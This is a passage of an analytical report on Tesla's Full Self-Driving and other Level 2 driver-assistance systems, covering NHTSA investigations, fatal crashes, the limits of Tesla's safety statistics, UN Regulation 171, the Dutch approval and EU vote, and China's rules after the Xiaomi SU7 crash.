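3. From this and the planned route, it produces a path, for example the positions the car should reach at half-second intervals over the next five seconds.
4. A controller works out the steering, acceleration and braking needed to follow the path. The car covers only the first fraction of a second of it before the network produces a new one.

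In the simplest form of training, software compares the network's path with the one a human driver took in the same situation, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference:

error = average of (predicted position − driver's position)²

This formula can favour a path that no driver took. Suppose a bin has fallen into the lane, and half of the drivers pass 1.5 metres to its left and half 1.5 metres to its right. The path with the smallest average error goes straight through the bin. Designers therefore often have the network output several paths, each with a probability, and then choose one.

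Learning from examples saves engineers from writing a rule for every situation, but the network can learn the wrong cue. Drivers waiting at a red light usually move off when it turns green, which is also when the cars beside them start to move. A network that relied partly on the other cars might set off on red when the next lane got a green arrow. There would be no faulty line of code to correct, so engineers would have to add training examples or a separate check, then test whether the change had made anything else worse.

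### Why rare errors are hard to catch

If the system made an error at one in every 10,000 traffic lights, a commuter who passes 20 lights a day would experience an error about once every 16 months. After thousands of correct stops, few people would still check every light.

Drivers also have little time to respond on city streets. Suppose FSD stops at a red light, then starts moving before the light turns green, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, with crossing traffic 6 metres ahead. With hard braking and the usual 0.2-second delay, the driver has to react within about two seconds to stop short of the traffic. Drivers in the simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens took 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond after looking away, so someone checking a phone at the light might barely stop in time.

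Even an attentive driver can't tell what the system will do next. A car that moves into the left lane may be preparing to turn or about to enter oncoming traffic, and the two can look the same for the first second. Taking over every time the car did something slightly odd would make FSD pointless, so drivers learn to wait. NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations focuses on whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision" by leaving too little time to intervene.

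### The investigation of traffic violations

NHTSA opened the case on October 7, 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and began with 58 reports, 44 of them complaints from owners. Fourteen reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

The table shows the main types of violation. Some reports appear in more than one row.

| Alleged behaviour | Complaints | Tesla's crash reports | Media reports |
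|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a red light, or not stopping properly for it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering oncoming lanes or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn lane, or turning from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely before driving into the junction. The camera may have misread the signal, or the network may have responded to something else, such as other cars moving off. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests that something about its layout or signals caused the errors. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but a fix for one junction might not help at similar ones.

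Fifty-eight reports amount to about one for every 50,000 cars. As with the Honda complaints, this is not a rate, and the car total includes every car equipped with FSD, however little its driver used it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) lists 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports as of December 3, 2025. In it, the agency asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and for its view of whether an attentive driver could have intervened. The timelines should be more useful than Tesla's opinion because they would show what the system detected, what it planned, and how much of that plan the driver could see.

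Tesla needed more time to answer NHTSA because in January it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla had found the records by keyword search and many were irrelevant, so the figure is not a count of violations. In a second memo with the same title, from March 2026, NHTSA set April 17 as the deadline for the last answers. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a decision since, so in December 2026 the case still seems to be a preliminary evaluation.

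### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other FSD investigation, which began in October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility, is further along. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists six more recent incidents that may be related.

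FSD relies only on cameras to monitor the road. Sunlight in a lens can turn part of the image white and hide a vehicle, and fog or dust can blur everything beyond a certain distance. After Tesla began to drop radar in 2021, it added software that is supposed to detect when the images are too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the problem or gave no alert until just before impact.

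An alert that late is nearly useless. Suppose dust limits the cameras to 60 metres and the car is travelling at 70 mph. A driver who responds in 1.5 seconds needs about 100 metres to stop, but the cameras can't detect a stationary car until it is 60 metres away, which the car covers in less than two seconds. The system therefore has to warn the driver or slow down when visibility drops, before there is any obstacle to detect.

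In Tesla's answers, NHTSA found further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar might have helped, since it works well in fog and dust and is good at detecting moving vehicles.

Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told investors in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates glare, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that closed the first stage of the case. Working from the sensor's raw readings could preserve detail that normal image processing discards, but it would help less with fog or dust, which scatter the light before it reaches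 the camera.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded visibility from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have been trying to make false alerts less annoying, but a driver who is looking away can easily miss a silent message. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what the company understood about relying on cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

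NHTSA also asks whether 15 public statements about FSD are accurate. In one, Tesla said FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" to someone who asked about texting while using FSD. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch the road and will be less ready to take over when the cameras can't see. Tesla's website does say, in smaller print, that drivers must supervise FSD.

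Tesla's answers were due by August 12, 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have published a later document, so this case also seems to be open in December 2026. The case could involve more than nine crashes, because Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of June 19, 2026, a 2025 Model 3 went straight through a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, where it killed Martha Avila, 76. The weather was clear and it was still light. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had switched FSD on but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

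Transport Topics (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, had said FSD wasn't engaged at the time of the crash, but the NTSB's preliminary report states that the driver "had engaged" it. The two accounts may be compatible. With Autopilot, pressing the accelerator leaves the steering on but stops the cruise control from braking. If FSD works similarly, it was partly on and partly overridden.

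The driver may also have been using FSD normally until just before the crash. A car accelerating at 5 metres per second squared takes only about four seconds to go from 30 mph to 73 mph, the speed Elluswamy gave for the crashed car.

The more important question is why the driver pressed the pedal. He told police that he had lost consciousness with Autopilot on. But his phone's search history included "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on July 1, Covering Katy reported. Avila's family is suing Tesla, alleging in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop.

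If the driver floored the accelerator deliberately, FSD probably had little to do with the crash. If he lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, the design matters more, because the car responded to the pedal with full power while heading towards a house. Drivers need to be able to override automatic systems, but few have a good reason to do so at full throttle near the end of a residential street. The NTSB has established that he overrode the system but has not yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web overstates the findings when it says the NTSB blamed the driver.

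### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations in the past decade into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, including the crash in Katy, according to Fortune (2026). Most public information about the other crashes comes from reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA introduced in 2021.

Carmakers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact and either someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed towing, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. The rule also covers crashes that set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian or cyclist. A 2025 amendment narrowed the rule, and towing alone apparently no longer triggers a report for Level 2 systems.

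The 30-second period is deliberately long, so it includes crashes in which the system disengaged, or the driver took over, just before impact. It also includes crashes in which the driver made an ordinary mistake after 20 seconds in full control.

Lambert found that Tesla redacts the description of what happened in 99.9% of its crash reports, and that it also redacts the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for in virtually all of them. Tesla claims these details are confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. The public version of a Tesla report still gives the city, month, time, type of road, vehicle and speed before the crash. Without the software version, readers often cannot tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot.

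Some crash reports also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's delays in reporting. Tesla said the delays were caused by a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

By September 2026 Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 crashes, about 85% of the industry's total. The order does not require carmakers to publish how many miles people drive with these systems on, so Tesla's crash count does not show that its systems are more dangerous than others. A hypothetical company with 4,000 crashes in 10 billion miles would have one per 2.5 million miles, half the rate of a company with 40 crashes in 50 million miles, or one per 1.25 million. Lambert, who is critical of Tesla, accepts that its drivers probably use such systems for more miles than any other carmaker's drivers do.

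### The fatal crashes matched to Tesla's reports

In a series of Electrek articles in autumn 2026, Lambert matched Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes in the local news by comparing the place, vehicle, outcome and time, which he converted to local time. The method seems sound, and it revealed a fact that the news stories had left out, but his headlines sometimes overstate the evidence.

In one of the crashes, on August 22 in Vineland, New Jersey, a 2021 Model Y ran off the left side of a highway, crossed the grass median, hit a tree and then struck an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, while Tesla's report lists the system's status as "Verified Engaged" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*). Both accounts could be true. The system may have steered off the road, or the driver may have taken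 over and swerved, and only the car's steering data could show which happened.

The other cases leave similar questions open:

- In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, as described by Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*. The system may have missed the sign, or the driver may have been pressing the accelerator, as George McGee was near Key Largo.
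- A Model Y turning left killed a teacher from Batavia. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, names FSD in the headline, but the article's summary mentions only "driver-assist". Autopilot does not make turns at junctions, so if a system was making this one, it was FSD. However, the driver could have taken over before the turn.
- In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in May and killed its driver, according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. Tesla's systems normally have a top speed of about 85 mph, so the driver was probably pressing the accelerator, as in Katy.

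In two earlier crashes, in October 2025, the Teslas were instead standing still. The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* reports that both cars had stopped in live motorway lanes with a driver-assistance system on. Other vehicles hit them from behind, and both drivers died. Gizmodo reports that the crashes happened in Florida and Arizona and that both cars were 2020 Model 3s.

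Phantom braking may explain these stops. Another possibility is that the drivers had fallen ill or asleep and the cars stopped because nobody responded to the alerts. In that case, a safeguard worked as designed but left the car in one of the most dangerous places to stop. Preventing phantom braking would require better detection, while protecting an unresponsive driver would require a system that can pull over.

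In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that the investigation had found three more cases. Together, these cases are a good argument for publishing the descriptions, which might immediately settle some of the questions, but they do not show how often FSD causes a death.

### Tesla's miles-per-crash figures

Tesla says that FSD makes driving safer. In November 2025 the company claimed on its website that drivers using FSD travelled about 5 million miles per "major" collision, compared with a little over 2 million for people driving Teslas manually with AEB and similar features on, and about 700,000 for the average US driver.

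Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another explosive restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner. It counts the collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact.

Tesla has a reasonable case for FSD's safety. Its cars record serious crashes automatically, so it doesn't depend on police reports. The five-second rule counts some crashes against FSD that happened just after the driver took over. Alcohol, fatigue and phones don't impair the software, and the cameras cover all directions at once. Tesla reports about a fivefold advantage even away from motorways.

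The sevenfold difference from the average driver is still misleading, partly because the two figures probably count different kinds of crash. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so one major collision per 700,000 miles would mean about 4.6 million vehicles in major collisions each year. But police record about 6 million crashes a year, and only 18% of them, about 1.1 million, involve an airbag deployment. Even if each of those involved two vehicles, the total would be 2.2 million vehicles, or one per 1.5 million miles, which would cut FSD's advantage from sevenfold to between threefold and fourfold. This correction is rough because police reports do not show when a seat-belt tensioner has fired.

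The cars and their owners differ too. The average American car is about 13 years old, and many cars of that age have no AEB. Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas avoids this problem, and Tesla presumably counts crashes the same way for both. In that comparison, FSD's advantage is a little over twofold.

The type of road could explain some of the rest. In 2021 interstates carried 26% of US mileage but had 10% of the crashes, so the risk per mile was less than a third of that on other roads. If people drove 70% of their FSD miles on interstates and their manual miles on the average mix of roads, they would have 37% fewer crashes per mile with FSD on even if it prevented none. The twofold advantage would then shrink to about 1.5. This assumes that serious crashes follow the same pattern as all crashes. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather or at awkward junctions, as Super Cruise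 users did in heavy traffic, which would leave the hardest miles in the manual total.

Tesla's figures also reflect the driver's corrections. Suppose FSD on its own would cause a major collision every 10,000 miles, and the driver prevents all but one in 500 of them, leaving one collision per 5 million miles. A system that would cause one every 100,000 miles, with a driver who missed one in 50, would give the same figure. The figure can therefore describe how safe FSD is with supervision, but it can't be used to justify less supervision or to predict how the car would perform without a driver.

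The collision rate also depends on how recently FSD must have been active for a crash to count. Tesla uses five seconds, NHTSA's visibility investigation uses 15, and the Standing General Order uses 30. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Suppose that over 500 million miles, 100 major collisions happen within five seconds of FSD use and another 40 happen between five and 30 seconds after it. Using 30 seconds instead of five would lower the miles per collision from 5 million to 3.6 million, although some of the extra crashes would have nothing to do with FSD.

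In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for some of the missing data, namely monthly mileage since July 2024 for FSD, Autopilot, cruise control and manual driving. To compare these modes fairly, researchers would also need the road type, the weather and the driver's recent takeovers, along with every serious crash counted under all three time periods. The mileage may be confidential, and NHTSA does not appear to have published it.

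A randomized experiment would be more convincing. Tesla already gives some owners free trials of FSD, and it could choose at random which cars get one first. Researchers would then count every major collision among the cars with the trial and those still waiting for it, whether or not FSD was on, so nobody would have to decide which crashes FSD caused. Drivers' choice of roads would not bias the result either.

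If each group had a million cars, each driven 1,000 miles a month, the group without FSD would have roughly 450 major collisions a month. If the other group used FSD for 30% of its miles and FSD halved the risk on those miles, that group would have about 15% fewer. One month of data would probably be enough to detect the difference, and three months would almost certainly be enough.

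## Rules for continuous assistance in Europe and China

Tesla could release Full Self-Driving in the United States without a regulator's approval, and NHTSA began investigating after crashes. In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before selling cars with such a system, and the main rules are in UN Regulation 171. China tightened its rules after a Xiaomi car crashed in March 2025, killing three people.

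### What UN Regulation 171 covers

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) took effect on September 22, 2024. UNECE is the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many countries elsewhere. The regulation covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed together over a stretch of driving, and treats them as SAE Level 2. It sets conditions for carmakers that choose to fit these systems but doesn't require carmakers to fit them, unlike the EU law on lane and speed assistance, which makes fitting mandatory.

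The older UN rule on steering has separate requirements for each function, which left no way to approve more capable systems. Under Regulation 171, which is more general, the carmaker declares what its system can do, on which roads and within what limits. The approval authority then audits the documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The carmaker must keep monitoring the system after sale.

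Many of the requirements are deliberately loose. A system that detects a risk of collision "shall aim to" avoid it or make it less severe. UNECE uses this phrase where it expects a system to succeed in general but accepts that it may sometimes fail. Unlike the US emergency braking standard, the main text sets no speed at which the car must always stop for an obstacle.

The car must also have AEB and either lane departure prevention or a lane departure warning. The system may start only if the driver has fastened the seat belt, the car can monitor the driver's attention, and the other required safety systems are working. Early versions of Autopilot would not have met these conditions, because they monitored the driver only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. BlueCruise as sold in the United States probably would not meet them either, because drivers can use it with AEB turned off.

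### The alert sequence

The car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze. The driver counts as inattentive when looking away from every area that matters for driving, and the instrument panel isn't one of those areas. The table shows the maximum delay for each alert after the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel. The limits for the first alerts apply above 10 km/h (6 mph).

| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road |
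|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 10 s |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 20 s |
| Order to take over the steering at once | 13 s | Not specified |
| Car begins to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 30 s |

If the car can't confirm that the driver is watching the road, the first hands-on request must come after 5 seconds instead of 10.

The car must therefore begin to stop sooner than the 35 seconds IIHS allows for a "good" grade. But at 130 km/h (81 mph), it travels 180 metres in the 5 seconds before the first request and 650 metres in 18 seconds. These alerts can end a long lapse of attention, but they can't protect a driver from a hazard that appears early in the lapse.

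If the driver never responds, the car must come to a safe stop. A system that can change lanes on a motorway must also be able to move to a slower lane or the hard shoulder when that is possible and safe. This reduces the danger of stopping in a live lane, as two Teslas did in the United States.

A 0.2-second glance at the road can end an alert, the same minimum that BlueCruise used in San Antonio. UNECE requires carmakers to deal with repeated short glances away, but the original text lets them choose the method. UNECE also acknowledges that a monitor cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

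### Names, speed limits and crash reports

A carmaker's manuals, videos and website must not mislead customers about the system's capabilities or level of automation. The introduction adds that carmakers should not advertise with terms that national authorities have judged misleading. This is weaker than a ban on particular names, because an authority must first judge a term misleading.

The system must show the speed limit it has detected. When that limit drops below the maximum speed set for the car, the system must automatically lower the maximum to match. Drivers may still choose a higher speed, but they may not set a margin that is automatically added to each new limit. BlueCruise's optional speed assistance allows such a margin, of up to 20 mph.

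Carmakers must tell the approval authority about any crash they learn of in which someone needed medical help or an airbag went off, if the system was on at any time in the five seconds before the crash. At least once a year, they must also report how far people have driven with the system active, how often it had to stop for an unresponsive driver, and what share of that distance people drove with their chosen speed above the limit. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the distance figures. In the United States, NHTSA has had to request such figures from Tesla.

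### Hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself

The first set of amendments, called the 01 series, has applied since September 26, 2025. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) lets a system stop asking for hands on the wheel on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. In return, the car must check the driver's eyes more strictly as speed rises. The limit for looking away stays at 5 seconds up to 60 km/h and then falls steadily to 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h:

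time limit = 5 − 1.5 × (speed − 60) / 70

At 120 km/h, the San Antonio car's speed, this gives 3.7 seconds before an alert, compared with the 5 seconds Ford's system allowed. A car still travels farther before an alert as its speed rises, from 83 metres at 60 km/h to 126 metres at 130 km/h.

The 01 series also deals with drivers who look up only to silence an alert. If a driver looks back at the road and then looks away again for at least one second within the next two seconds, the car must repeat the alert immediately. This rule might not have triggered a repeat alert for the San Antonio driver, who was looking at the screen again within about three seconds of his last alert. The car must also issue an alert if the driver's gaze doesn't move for a long time, which could mean the driver is staring blankly. Carmakers must design the system so that a tap on the wheel doesn't count as holding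 it.

A driver who keeps ignoring the system's requests loses access to it for at least 30 minutes. This lockout follows one automatic stop for an unresponsive driver, at most two orders to take over, or at most three stronger requests within 30 minutes. The original text required a lockout only after more than one automatic stop, but that lockout lasted for the rest of the trip.

The same amendments allow the car to start a manoeuvre, such as overtaking a lorry, without the driver's confirmation. The car must announce the manoeuvre early enough for the driver to refuse, and may not begin it within seven seconds of an alert about the driver's eyes. It may do this only on motorways and while the hands-on requests are active, so a driver cannot use hands-free steering and automatic overtaking at the same time.

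The 02 series removes that separation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), the series covers manoeuvres that the system starts during hands-free driving or away from motorways. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that the driver must still keep a hand on the wheel on city streets. The new text refers to "highway-like" roads, which have no junctions, level crossings or marked pedestrian crossings on the carriageway.

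The UN committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Countries then have six months to object, so the series cannot take effect before mid-December.

In January, before the vote, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions before amending them again, and Norway's asked a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds new uses and does not correct safety problems in the previous one. This did not answer their question, and an amendment that permits hands-free overtaking needs evidence that drivers supervise hands-free steering well. The parent committee responded by inviting countries to send safety data. Norway welcomed the better driver monitoring but warned that the new permissions might bring assistance too close to automated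 driving.

### How the Netherlands approved Tesla's system

Electrek (2026) reported that RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, granted FSD a "European type approval with provisional validity in the Netherlands" in April 2026. The approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that Article 39 lets a member state make an exception for technology that common rules don't yet cover. FSD needed the exception because it turns at junctions by itself and allows hands-free driving in cities, and the 01 series permits neither. According to RDW, Ford had used the same route for BlueCruise on motorways.

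The assessment took 18 months. The programme included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 4,500 track scenarios and over 13,000 rides with customers on board. RDW also did more than 3,000 hours of its own testing, according to Tesla North's *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026).

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes how the authority compared test cars running the system in Europe with a baseline of recent Teslas without FSD. RDW's own analysts also repeated Tesla's statistical analysis, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Dutch RDW goes fully transparent on its Tesla FSD Supervised approval process*.

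The baseline is sensible, but 1.6 million kilometres is very little driving for measuring serious crashes. By Tesla's American figures, people driving its cars manually have about one major collision every 3.3 million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet without FSD would have had about a 60% chance of completing the programme with no major collision. The comparison must therefore have relied mostly on less serious events, such as hard braking or drivers' interventions, which are less direct evidence of safety.

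RDW also reported 24 million kilometres with no relevant incidents. If "relevant incidents" includes every major collision, the result is encouraging, because manually driven Teslas would have had about seven over that distance at the American rate. Even then, the true rate could be as high as one per 8 million kilometres, which is the rate Tesla claims for FSD in the United States (one per 5 million miles). If the phrase includes only incidents that the system caused, the result can't be compared with the figure for manual driving, which includes collisions from every cause.

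Test drivers may also supervise more carefully than owners, whose attention can slip within weeks, as in the Volvo study. RDW said FSD benefits road safety when people use it correctly. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) challenged this claim within days. RDW's claim covers only correct use, but most of the crashes described in earlier sections involved drivers who did not use the system correctly.

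Under the approval, the driver remains legally responsible and must be able to take over at once. Just Auto reported that the car monitors the driver's eyes, issues warnings, and can switch the system off for a time if the driver isn't attentive. RDW also stated that the European and American versions are not comparable. If so, American crashes and Tesla's American safety figures are both weaker evidence about how safe the European version is.

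Outsiders can check little of this. According to The Next Web, RDW kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, treating the reasoning as commercial secrets. It published its explanation only after members of parliament questioned the responsible minister on June 16. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis from a description of the method, though the headline of Alvarez's article calls the authority "fully transparent".

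### The vote in the European Union

An approval under Article 39 applies at first only in the country that grants it, but other member states may accept it on their own roads. *Tesla's Level 2++ Supervised Full Self-Driving Approved In Belgium* (Shahan, 2026) reported that Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the approval of Tesla's system by mid-June, though Tesla still had to pass some tests in Belgium. AUTO BILD's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?* later reported that seven countries allowed the system.

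For Tesla's FSD (Supervised) to be approved across the EU, the Dutch regulator RDW had to put the case to a committee of member states. RDW told the European Commission in April that it would do so (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

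Tesla has made concessions since then. Stan (2026) reports in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* that Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval in October, when Tesla was offering to rename the system. RDW has since approved the name Tesla Assisted Driving, which will appear on the car's display and in the manual.

Afonso (2026) reported on November 3, in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, that Tesla also cut the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%. Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car could previously do 75 km/h and can now do 55. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 1 g needs about 53 metres to stop from 75 km/h and 35 metres from 55 km/h. It is surprising that RDW accepted the original margin, since Regulation 171 forbids a standing margin above the limit.

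Italy's support in mid-November brought the number of countries in favour to 12, three short of the minimum, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The other 15 are not necessarily opposed. The committee has postponed its meeting more than once and may vote on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (December 1, 2026). EU-wide approval requires the committee to vote in favour.

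ETSC objects to the procedure as well as the system. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complains that a committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's approval. ETSC is right that the main evidence should be public before other countries rely on it. But having a second authority repeat all of RDW's tests would be expensive and might not show how owners behave.

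Driver monitoring is also disputed in the United States. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that a US congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works, after people filmed 43 Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep at the wheel. The videos cannot show how common this is, but they give European countries a good reason to ask how the version RDW approved responds when a driver falls asleep.

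### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric saloon hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui province, eastern China, killing all three people in the car. Roadworks had closed the car's side of the road, and traffic had to cross to the other carriageway. The car was using Xiaomi's motorway assistance, which steers, controls speed and follows a route under the driver's supervision.

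Xiaomi published this timeline three days later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The assistance is switched on, with the car at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | The car gives a mild distraction warning |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the wheel |
| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and begins to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
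| 22:44:26 | The driver has the pedal 38% of the way down |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; its last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h (60 mph) |

The driver had two to four seconds between the obstacle warning and the impact, so the barrier was between 60 and 125 metres away when the warning came. At 116 km/h, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes perfectly needs about 100 metres to stop. Most drivers could therefore have avoided the crash only if the distance was close to 125 metres.

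This driver seems to have responded within about a second, which is quick. In the published data, the brake pedal was never close to fully pressed, but a driver who has just looked up and seen that the road is closed may try to steer around the barrier before braking fully. The earlier warnings suggest lapses in attention, but the last one came more than seven minutes before the obstacle warning and shows little about what the driver was doing at the end.

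If the car had braked at 1 g from the moment of the warning, it would have stopped in about 53 metres, probably short of the barrier. However, Xiaomi said that the AEB on this version responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers but not to obstacles such as cones and water-filled barriers. A Tesla had failed to brake for a motorway barrier in Mountain View seven years earlier.

The European rules might not have prevented this crash. Under the 01 series, a hands-free system must prompt the driver to put their hands on the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a limit it can foresee. If it detects the limit later, it may tell the driver to take over immediately, provided the carmaker has convinced the authority that drivers can cope. The system must also "aim to" respond to roadworks and closed lanes, so one that sometimes fails to respond could still comply.

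### China's response

On April 16, less than three weeks after the crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called carmakers to a meeting and told them to stop using terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for systems that a driver must supervise. The approved term is "combined driver assistance", which refers to the combination of steering and speed control.

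The ministry also told carmakers not to use customers as testers of unfinished software. Carmakers must test an update properly before sending it to cars already on the road, and get approval if it changes how the assistance drives. This restricts the common practice of releasing a new function to a few thousand volunteers and correcting it as problems appear. These requirements could also delay a fix for a dangerous fault, so the rules need a quick procedure for urgent repairs.

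In September 2025 the ministry published a draft of a mandatory national standard for combined driver assistance. It divides systems into those that stay in one lane, those that can also change lanes, and those that follow a navigation route. More capable systems must meet more requirements. Like the UN regulation, the draft combines track and road tests with an audit of how the carmaker manages safety. The car must monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and record what the assistance was doing.

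China's draft standard proposed a start date of January 1, 2027. China was still developing it in January 2026, when its representative questioned the UN amendments, so the final requirements and date may differ.

China has also used recalls. Its market regulator announced one in the same month as the draft, less than six months after the crash. Under the recall, Xiaomi would update the software of nearly 117,000 SU7s because their motorway assistance might not recognise or handle some unusual situations well enough.

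### The case for each approach

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 systems. Carmakers decide for themselves when a system is ready, and NHTSA can investigate and press for a recall if it finds a safety defect. The NTSB has asked for federal guidelines, but none existed when FSD or BlueCruise went on sale.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows in advance which safeguards work. Regulation 171 allows a driver to end an alert with a 0.2-second glance, and a carmaker that meets every such limit may have little reason to do better. A recall can deal with any dangerous design, including one that regulators did not foresee, and it reaches cars already on the road. American buyers have also been able to use FSD since late 2020, so if supervised driving prevents crashes, Europe's later start has led to avoidable deaths.

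The American approach instead delays action on systems already on sale. Tesla recalled Autopilot in December 2023, more than seven years after Joshua Brown died near Williston in May 2016. An authority applying Regulation 171 would have rejected a system that monitored drivers only through steering-wheel torque before the first sale. Advance approval also lets regulators see the carmaker's test results without first having to show that something may be defective.

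European oversight is weaker once the cars are on sale. Regulation 171 requires carmakers to report crashes to the authority that approved the car, but those reports can be spread among national authorities, and the public doesn't see them. American crash reports are public, although Tesla redacts most of the important details in its own. ETSC says Europe is "driving blind" because it has no central agency that collects and investigates these crashes, which is a slight overstatement since carmakers do have to report them.

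China's main advantage is that it makes binding rules quickly. A mandatory standard applies to every carmaker, so a cautious company doesn't lose sales to one that skimps on monitoring. The restriction on advertising is also clearer than its European equivalent, and it took effect within weeks, whereas California needed years of proceedings to stop Tesla using the name "Autopilot". However, changing a system's name doesn't improve its ability to detect a barrier. Speed also has a drawback, because officials who write rules soon after a notorious crash may focus too narrowly on its particular causes.

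A country could combine these approaches by requiring approval before sale, publishing the mileage and crash data that carmakers already have to report, and keeping the power to order recalls. Europe could publish that data without changing any of the technical requirements in Regulation 171.
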